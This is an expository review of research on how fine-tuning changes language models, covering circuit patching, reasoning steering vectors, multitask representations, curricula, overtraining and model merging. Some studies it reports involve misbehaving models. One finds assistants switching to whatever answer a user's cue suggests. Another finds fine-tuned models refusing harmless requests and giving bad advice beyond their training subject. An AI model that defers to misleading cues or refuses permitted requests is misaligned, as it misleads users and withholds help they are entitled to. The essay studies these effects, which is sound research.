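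A little training was enough to bring the habit of following misleading cues into the chat format. Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples without misleading cues. On questions chosen because Meta's assistant version flips to the cued option, the new model picked that option 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the sample of examples. A model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time. The eight heads previously found in Meta's assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the new model's flips, while random heads reversed at most 3%. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect on behaviour, but the same heads accounted for less of it.

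The short training produced a worse assistant. Without a cue, these models answered about half the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the model trained on 939,000 examples. The patching results are therefore safer to rely on than the 86% to 94% figures, because they include only answers that were right without the cue.

Some of the same effect appeared without fine-tuning. When Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question, the base model's rate of choosing the cued option rose from 22% to 69%. Patching six of the heads undid about half of the flips this caused. I think this is the strongest evidence that pretraining built the circuit, because the base model's weights were unchanged.

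### What the last training stage adds

The post-training of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 ends with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the option it pointed to, before and after the reinforcement learning. The effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant.

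The exception was the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. Its last training stage changed the weights 45 times less, relative to their size, than that of the 8-billion-weight version, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues replaced one version's attention patterns with the other's in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend most to the cued letter. The version kept its own weights for everything else. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, this moved the version's response 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. The exchange worked in both directions, in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

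Before the experiment, Gupta and colleagues had required these six layers to have more than twice the effect of any control set. The layers did not meet this requirement in Tulu, where some random sets of layers moved the response 63% to 74% of the way. Those sets happened to include the layer with the circuit's most important output head. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out that layer and the others known to matter, and none moved the response by as much as 30%. This supports their explanation, but they devised the better control after seeing the first one fail.

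Gupta and colleagues also caution that the exchange used one pair of models from each family and fewer than 60 questions per pair, and that most of the other tests were single runs. They copied only part of each model's weights, so they claim only that post-training did not build this particular circuit. The post-training recipe also matters, since Meta's assistant is clearly less susceptible to cues than Tulu-3, although both start from the same base model.

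### Five components and most of the gain

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) examines deliberate specialisation, whereas Gupta and colleagues studied an unwanted behaviour that nobody had tried to train. Asiaee fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on 1,024 examples from one of three domains: school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and yes–no–maybe questions about biomedical research (PubMedQA). Asiaee then patched each of the model's 408 components (384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks) from the fine-tuned model into the base model, ranked them by their effect, and patched the top few together.

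The score was the average log-probability, in nats, of the tokens in the correct answer, including its end marker. A gain of one nat means a token is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Domain | Gain from fine-tuning | Due to the end marker | Recovered by 3 components | By 5 | By 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.21 nats | 6% | 22% | 34% | 69% |
| MMLU | 3.82 nats | 89% | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| PubMedQA | 8.38 nats | 60–63% | 92% | 103% | 102% |

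A figure above 100% means the mixture of the two models did slightly better than the specialist. Choosing the components to patch by how much their activations had changed worked much less well. On GSM8K, patching a few of the most changed components made the base model worse, so a large change in activation is a poor sign of importance.

In the two domains where five components recovered over 90% of the gain, most of the gain came from learning to stop after a one-word answer, which a few components might well control. On GSM8K, where answers average 98 tokens and the end marker hardly matters, five components recovered only a third of the gain.

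The specialists were not very good at their subjects either. On MMLU the fine-tuned model got 24% right, where guessing would give 25%. On PubMedQA it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions. Asiaee used log-probability because accuracy barely differed between the models. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, five components similarly accounted for 94% of the gain on PubMedQA, but this was a single run, and the end marker again made up over half of the gain. The study therefore shows that a change in answering style can be concentrated in a few components, but it is much weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

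### A concentrated effect can come from a widespread change

Copying the activations of five components from a fine-tuned model into the base model can recover a performance gain even if fine-tuning changed every weight. For example, a network might have 20 layers that each add a little to a running total, and one late component that reads the total and determines the answer. Fine-tuning could make each of the 20 layers add slightly more while leaving the late component's weights unchanged. Copying the late component's activation into the base model would then recover the entire gain, because that activation reflects all 20 changes. The patch identifies the component where the changes combine, but the weights that produced the gain are in the 20 layers.

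Asiaee proves that if fine-tuning changed the computations of only a few components, patching all of them reproduces the specialist exactly. But successful patching does not imply that only those components changed. The same caution applies to the fetching heads in Llama-7B, because they come at the end of their circuit and receive the output of earlier heads, which fine-tuning may have improved.

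Adding up single-component results can also mislead. Suppose component $u$ affects the answer only through $v$. Patching either one alone restores the gain, and so does patching both, but their separate scores add up to twice the gain. Asiaee therefore used single scores to rank the components and measured the chosen sets directly.

A good place to patch also need not be a good place to train. A patch supplies the specialist's activation ready-made, but training has to find weights that produce it. Asiaee separates the two problems in a bound on the error of a model trained only near a set $S$ of components:

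$$\text{error of local training} \le \text{error of the specialist} + L\,(\delta_S + \varepsilon_S)$$

$\delta_S$ is how far the patched model's outputs are from the specialist's, and $\varepsilon_S$ is how far the best available local update is from the patched model. $L$ measures how strongly the error depends on the outputs. Good patching makes $\delta_S$ small, but $\varepsilon_S$ may still be large.

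Asiaee tested this by training LoRA updates with the same number of trainable parameters in different parts of the model. On GSM8K, the average error was 1.31 nats when the updates were applied to layers chosen by patching, 1.28 for randomly chosen layers, and 1.23 when the updates were spread over all layers. On the other two domains, the layers chosen by patching came out slightly ahead, but by less than the variation between runs. The comparison put patching at some disadvantage, because Asiaee chose the layers by their attention heads even though MLP blocks were among the most important components.

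### Knowing when to reason

Models trained to reason at length before answering are a harder test, because they do much better than their base models on difficult problems. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this improvement without changing the base model's weights.

They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, such as checking a result, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its activations. They then had the base model generate solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

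This hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement on maths problems for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with vectors added at only 5% to 12% of the tokens. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. The hybrid recovered only 11% of the improvement for four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions.

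Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones. This agrees with the 13-parameter experiments, in which reinforcement learning achieved more with tiny updates than training on written solutions. The choice of step matters, since in two of the reinforcement-learning models, adding randomly chosen vectors from the set cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and meaningless vectors of the same length made the base model worse.

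But the hybrid depends on the reasoning model more than the title suggests. The reasoning model determines when each intervention happens, and the vectors are trained on its next tokens. The low figure for imitation is also ambiguous, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, because the method may have failed to find suitable vectors. Larger base models recovered more of the improvement from imitation, about 15% to 20%, perhaps because they could already perform more of the steps.

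Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found a similar division among 12 simpler behaviours. As a transformer reads a prompt, it stores each token's keys and values for later tokens to use. Loos and Eberle had a fine-tuned model read the prompt and then had the base model write the answer using the stored keys and values. If the base model shows the new behaviour, fine-tuning must have changed how the model reads the prompt, and the base model must already be able to produce the behaviour from what was stored.

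Habits such as replying in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred. Tendencies such as giving bad advice outside the subject of the training data also transferred to a large extent. Skills such as extracting records into a structured format, or turning English requests into parse trees, mostly did not transfer. The fine-tuned model generally kept these skills even when it used the base model's stored values for the prompt, so the skills depended on the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote the answer.

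Those weights might contain a new circuit or reactivate an existing one at every token, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. The results also come from LoRA at one learning rate. With full fine-tuning or higher learning rates, the fine-tuned models depended less on how they had processed the prompt.

### New connections between old components

Prakash and colleagues chose a task that the base model could already do fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that this choice favours finding a circuit the base model already had. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and other models on five kinds of maths problem that the base models did badly, and extracted a circuit at several points during fine-tuning. They counted the components and edges that changed from one point to the next, and divided each count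 by the number in the initial circuit.

The connections between components (edges) changed two to three times as much as the components themselves. Most of the changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers stayed nearly the same. On this evidence, fine-tuning builds a new circuit largely by connecting existing components in new ways.

I put less weight on the ratio than Wang and colleagues do. Their circuits contained 5% of the model's edges, which in Pythia-1.4B means thousands of edges between about 400 components. With so many edges, most components are probably in the circuit both before and after fine-tuning, so the list of components can't change much. Edge lists are also unstable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found by repeating extractions in a Pythia model of the same size. Wang and colleagues did check that their circuits were more stable than those of an untrained network,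 and the changes shrank as accuracy levelled off, so the changes probably aren't all noise.

Wang and colleagues found some practical support for the idea that edges matter. When they gave more of the LoRA parameters to the layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy was about 2.5% higher on average than with ordinary LoRA using a similar number of parameters.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, approached the same problem through training. If a base model can't yet do a task, studying it may not reveal which parts it will need. They fine-tuned only a fifth of Mistral-7B's weights on arithmetic and compared several ways of choosing them. Choosing weights that seemed important in the base model gave 56% accuracy, not far above the 44% from choosing at random. Choosing again after a very brief trial run of fine-tuning gave 87%, and choosing from a forecast that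 extended the trial run's direction gave 99%.

The parts that matter after fine-tuning can differ from those that seem to matter before it, but the evidence for a new circuit is indirect because accuracy was the measure. Training all the weights gave only 16% accuracy, which suggests the training settings suited some methods much better than others.

### A proof that fine-tuning can learn a new feature

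Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that fine-tuning can add something that was absent from pretraining. In their model, the correct answer to an input $x$ depends on $m+1$ features, each a direction $w_i$:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$$

After pretraining, the network has one neuron for each of the first $m$ features and one spare neuron with very small random weights. Fine-tuning has to turn the spare neuron towards the missing direction without disturbing the others.

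It succeeds because small neurons turn faster. Boursier and Flammarion let the output weights adjust much faster than the neurons' incoming weights. Each neuron then keeps its length, and the speed at which it changes direction is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}$$

Other things being equal, a neuron with a length of 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one with a length of 1, so the spare neuron can learn the new feature before the old neurons have moved noticeably. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to the input dimension, regardless of how many features the network already has. A network that starts from random weights cannot learn the whole task from that many examples.

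Here the two halves of the fifth claim work together, which they do in none of the experiments above. Because the network keeps its old features, it doesn't have to relearn most of the task, and the spare neuron can learn the missing feature. But the proof assumes that the inputs are random, the features are all at right angles to one another, pretraining has learned the old ones perfectly, and exactly one is missing. It shows that fine-tuning can learn a new feature under these conditions without relearning most of the task, but not whether this happens in language models.

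### Telling a new circuit from a stronger one

Many of these disagreements come from calling different things "new". Fine-tuning might use an old circuit more often, improve its weights, connect old components differently, or create a feature that the base model did not have. Any of these could produce a better score or a changed list of edges. The most informative tests examine the base model's versions of the parts that turned out to matter after fine-tuning.

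| Test on the base model | If fine-tuning strengthened an old circuit | If it built a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the parts with a prompt or an added vector | Some of the ability appears | The ability does not appear |
| Copy an intermediate result from one prompt to another | The answer shifts as predicted, perhaps weakly | There is no consistent shift |
| Ablate the parts | The base model loses what little of the ability it had | It loses nothing specific to the task |

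In the first two rows, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, because a vector that makes the base model perform the task means most of the machinery must already have been there, whereas failing to find one may mean the researcher looked in the wrong place. The third test is useful only for tasks on which the base model does better than chance, so it can't be used for those where fine-tuning is most likely to have created a new circuit.

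Evidence for a new circuit therefore also has to come from the fine-tuned model. Researchers would have to identify an intermediate result that the fine-tuned model depends on, show that the same methods don't find it in the base model, and locate the weights that produce it. Resetting those weights to their pretrained values should then remove the new ability and leave older ones intact. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would show how much the circuit varies between runs. None of these studies does all of this for a skill that a language model lacked before fine-tuning.

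## When broad pretraining does not make later learning easier

If many tasks share a circuit, a fact learned through one of them should become available to the rest. Testing this requires knowing exactly what the tasks have in common, which Core Francisco Park ensured in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* by building every task on the same map.

### One map and seven tasks

Park took the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, placed them on a flat plane and named each city with a random number. Small six-layer transformers then learned to answer seven kinds of question:

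- the distance between two cities;
- the compass direction from one city to another;
- the angle formed by three cities;
- the area of a triangle;
- the perimeter of a polygon;
- whether a city lies inside the shape formed by others;
- whether two line segments cross.

The networks never saw a coordinate. But a network that has worked out where the cities are can use this knowledge for every task.

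Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet and the compass task separate clusters. Park compared these arrangements using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, this method makes a table of how similar its representations are for every pair of cities. After centring the tables $K$ and $L$ of two networks, it calculates

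$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

Some pairs of single-task networks scored as low as 0.48, but every pair of networks trained on two tasks scored above 0.84 in the fifth layer. Even networks with no task in common averaged about 0.85 once each had learned two or three tasks. The multitask scaling hypothesis predicts this convergence. In one case, broad training also helped directly: networks could not learn the line-crossing task alone but learned it when Park paired it with any other task.

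### Adding a hundred invented cities

Park next trained one network on all seven tasks. Its main directions of variation showed a recognisable world map. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on 100,000 questions about them, all from a single task. Park also included some of the original questions in the fine-tuning data to keep the network from forgetting its other skills.

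If the network uses one map for everything, learning the new cities through one task should let it answer all seven kinds of question about them. Park scored this on a scale from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for answers as good as those about ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is

$$\frac{\log(e_0/e)}{\log(e_0/e_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where $e_0$ is the error on Atlantis before fine-tuning and $e$ the error afterwards. If the error starts at 1,000, falls to 100, and is 10 for ordinary cities, the score is 0.5.

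The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning on angles substantially improved the answers to all the other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances, the network could answer only distance questions about the new cities. Missing information does not explain this failure. The distances from a city to three known cities are enough to locate it unless the three lie on one line, and each new city appeared in at least a thousand training questions on average.

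Knowledge tended to spread further between two tasks when networks trained separately on those tasks had similar representations. Even this partial relationship is surprising, because the similarity scores came from single-task networks, while the network that Park fine-tuned had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to have one map for them.

### A task that blocks the others

The distance task also interfered when Park combined it with another task. Park fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. For example, if training on angles alone gives a score of 0.8 on perimeters and training on distances alone gives 0.1, training on both should give 0.8. Several pairs did clearly worse than expected, and all of them included distance.

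Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from the network's representations of ordinary cities, then applied it to the new Atlantis cities to see where the network had placed them. The errors were nearly ten times as large when fine-tuning had included distances. Park's explanation is that training on distances stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use.

In a control where pretraining included the invented cities from the start, the probe located them as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis did not cause the problem. A network with about four times as many weights still did poorly on pairs that included distance.

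Park concludes that a representation can be modular in the forward pass, when the network computes an answer, but not in the backward pass, when gradient descent computes how to change the weights. The seven-task network may use one map to answer questions, yet gradient descent can reduce the error on distances without placing a new city on that map. Alternatively, the map may already have been fractured in ways the probe could not detect.

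The evidence that some tasks block the spread of knowledge comes from one task in small networks, and Park describes the link with representational similarity as correlational. Still, the experiment shows that shared representations are not always enough to make later learning easy.

### Learning two skills together or in turn

Sometimes fine-tuning should change one skill and leave the others alone. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the order of pretraining affects how easy this is. Two-layer transformers read four strings of five tokens, each followed by an answer. Across the four strings, the answer was either always the first token or always the last, and the network had to infer which rule applied and use it on a fifth string.

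In the balanced schedule, the two rules were equally common throughout training. In the imbalanced schedule, 90% of the early examples used the copy-last rule, and this share gradually fell to 50%. Bruijns and colleagues trained 100 networks on each schedule, then replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average to see which tasks depended on that attention.

| | Imbalanced | Balanced |
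|---|---|---|
| Networks that solved new examples of both tasks | 100 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Copy-first accuracy after ablation | 2% | 52% |
| Copy-last accuracy after ablation | 99% | 43% |

The ablation results include only networks that had learned both tasks. Both tasks depended on the same attention block in the balanced networks, but only copy-first needed it in the imbalanced ones. Activation patching gave similar results. In the imbalanced networks, copy-last relied mainly on the second layer's MLP block, though the two tasks' circuits partly overlapped.

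The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task, by outputting a special token, and to keep doing the other. The imbalanced networks learned this with little effect on the other task. The balanced networks also refused many examples of that task, especially early in fine-tuning. Across a range of training settings, networks with more specialised circuits tended to have less of this spillover, including a few that developed such circuits under the balanced schedule.

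The ablated networks scored 2% on copy-first and 99% on copy-last, which suggests that they almost always copied the last token. The imbalanced networks may therefore have learned copy-last as a default and copy-first as an exception, which is not quite the same as learning two independent circuits. Copy-last also received more training overall in the imbalanced schedule, so the schedules differed in more than order.

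A second experiment avoided this difference in total exposure. Bruijns and colleagues trained networks on short profiles of people, with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". They compared two training schedules with the same amount of rule-breaking text. One spread it evenly, and the other put most of it later in training. After fine-tuning on profiles that followed the rules, both groups of networks rarely broke them in freely generated text. When prompts tested particular rules directly, the networks that had started with mostly rule-following text broke fewer of them.

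Kumar and colleagues suggested that a model might develop separate mechanisms for arithmetic and calculus because it learns both at once. In the copying experiment, however, learning two tasks at once led to a shared mechanism. The difference may be that calculus needs arithmetic that already works, whereas neither copying task depends on the other.

### Sharing carries damage as well as improvements

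Suppose a language model uses one adder for both shopping bills and recipe quantities. If fine-tuning on bills corrects a mistake in the adder, the model also gets better at adding recipe quantities. But if a shop wants its totals rounded up to the next whole pound, and fine-tuning builds this rule into the adder, then 1.5 litres plus 0.75 litres becomes 3 litres in a recipe. With two separate adders, the rounding rule would not affect recipes, but neither would the correction.

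The same trade-off appears in the mathematics of gradient descent. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the error on tasks A and B, which show how each error responds to changes in the weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ on task A changes the error on task B by about

$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the tasks use entirely different weights, the product is zero and B stays the same. If they share weights, B improves when the product is positive and gets worse when it is negative.

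Whether sharing is useful therefore depends on the change. A new city's location should affect every task, but a refusal should affect only one. A network with a shared core and a separate adapter for each task could handle both, provided training changed the core for facts and the adapter for exceptions. Gradient descent does not reliably do this. In Park's network, training on distances kept a fact out of the shared map. In the balanced networks that Bruijns and colleagues studied, training put the refusal into the shared attention block instead of changing only the last step before the output.

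### More pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Pretraining a model for too long can also make it harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on several general tests. It was roughly as good as a version with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

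To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had a similar effect. More pretraining helps at first despite this growing sensitivity, but eventually the harm from the sensitivity can exceed the benefit.

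Springer and colleagues also proved that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network. Such a network learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the error by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives noise another way to do harm. With $d$ dimensions and noise of standard deviation $\gamma$, the change in the error after adding noise is roughly

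$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this becomes $2\sigma - \sigma^2$. Learning a feature of strength 3 reduces the disturbed network's error by 3, but learning one of strength 1 increases it by 1. Learning any feature weaker than 2 therefore increases the disturbed network's error, even though it helps the undisturbed network.

A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning can limit the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Much of the problem is that the model loses old abilities, but there is also some evidence that it becomes less able to learn new ones. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports, from more than 450 training runs, that the gains from a second stage of pretraining level off when the original model is overtrained.

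### Lost redundancy is one possible cause

One explanation is that long pretraining fills the model's capacity, so it can fit new data only by losing something it has already learned. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) describe this explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* but think it is incomplete. It would be consistent with the absence of the effect in the larger OLMo model, which had seen far fewer tokens per weight.

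Rofin and colleagues' own explanation concerns the learning rate during pretraining, which developers usually lower towards the end. Lowering it improves the model's predictions but can leave the model in a sharper part of the error landscape, where small changes to the weights do more harm. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

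Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and longer training still made these models more sensitive. So the presence of a final decay cannot be the whole explanation. But with their schedule, a longer run also includes more steps at low learning rates. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports a different result for quantisation, which means storing weights less precisely. When the researchers trained models at a constant learning rate and then lowered it, quantisation did similar damage after 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. Quantisation isn't fine-tuning, but this suggests that more data need not make a model more fragile.

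The strongest evidence against filled capacity comes from changing how a model trains without changing its size. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also work well. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the error, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The aim is to reduce the curvature $\kappa$ in the approximation

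$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code. Fine-tuning raised the error on general text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with the new method, although both groups of models learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when they compared models that had predicted general text equally well before fine-tuning. Using the method for only the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on maths problems, but it did not help with a dataset about music.

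Simpler changes to pretraining can help too. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the learning rate constant to the end. Before fine-tuning, their model with 8 billion weights scored 0.8 points below the best model with a conventional schedule. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above the best one. For a model with 1 billion weights, the advantage after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar reversal with weight decay. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the best text predictions, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

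Given these results, filled capacity is unlikely to be the only cause, though it may still contribute. Whether lost redundancy explains the fragility of overtrained models also depends on what redundancy means. If it means that the weights can change with little loss in performance, then overtrained models have lost redundancy by definition, and saying so only restates that they are fragile.

### Specialists that train too long merge badly

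Fine-tuning can also go on for too long if the specialists will later have to share one set of weights. Developers sometimes merge several specialists that started from the same model $\theta_0$. One common method adds up the changes each specialist made and applies a scaled version of the total:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_t(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, merged specialists after different amounts of training. On seven language tasks, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% after 256 steps to 81.9% after 2,048. Over the same period, the merged model's accuracy fell by 2.4 to 4.6 points with every merging method except simple averaging, which gave poorer results overall. The pattern was similar on eight image-recognition tasks.

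Late in training, the image specialists were mostly memorising a small number of difficult examples. Their weight changes increasingly conflicted, and the merged models lost many of the difficult examples the specialists had learned. However, leaving these examples out of training made the merged models worse, so some of what the specialists learned from them was useful. Horoi and colleagues got better results by stopping each language specialist when its accuracy on separate validation questions levelled off. These specialists were about as accurate as those trained for 2,048 steps, and the merged models were about four to five points better with the two more effective merging methods tested this way.
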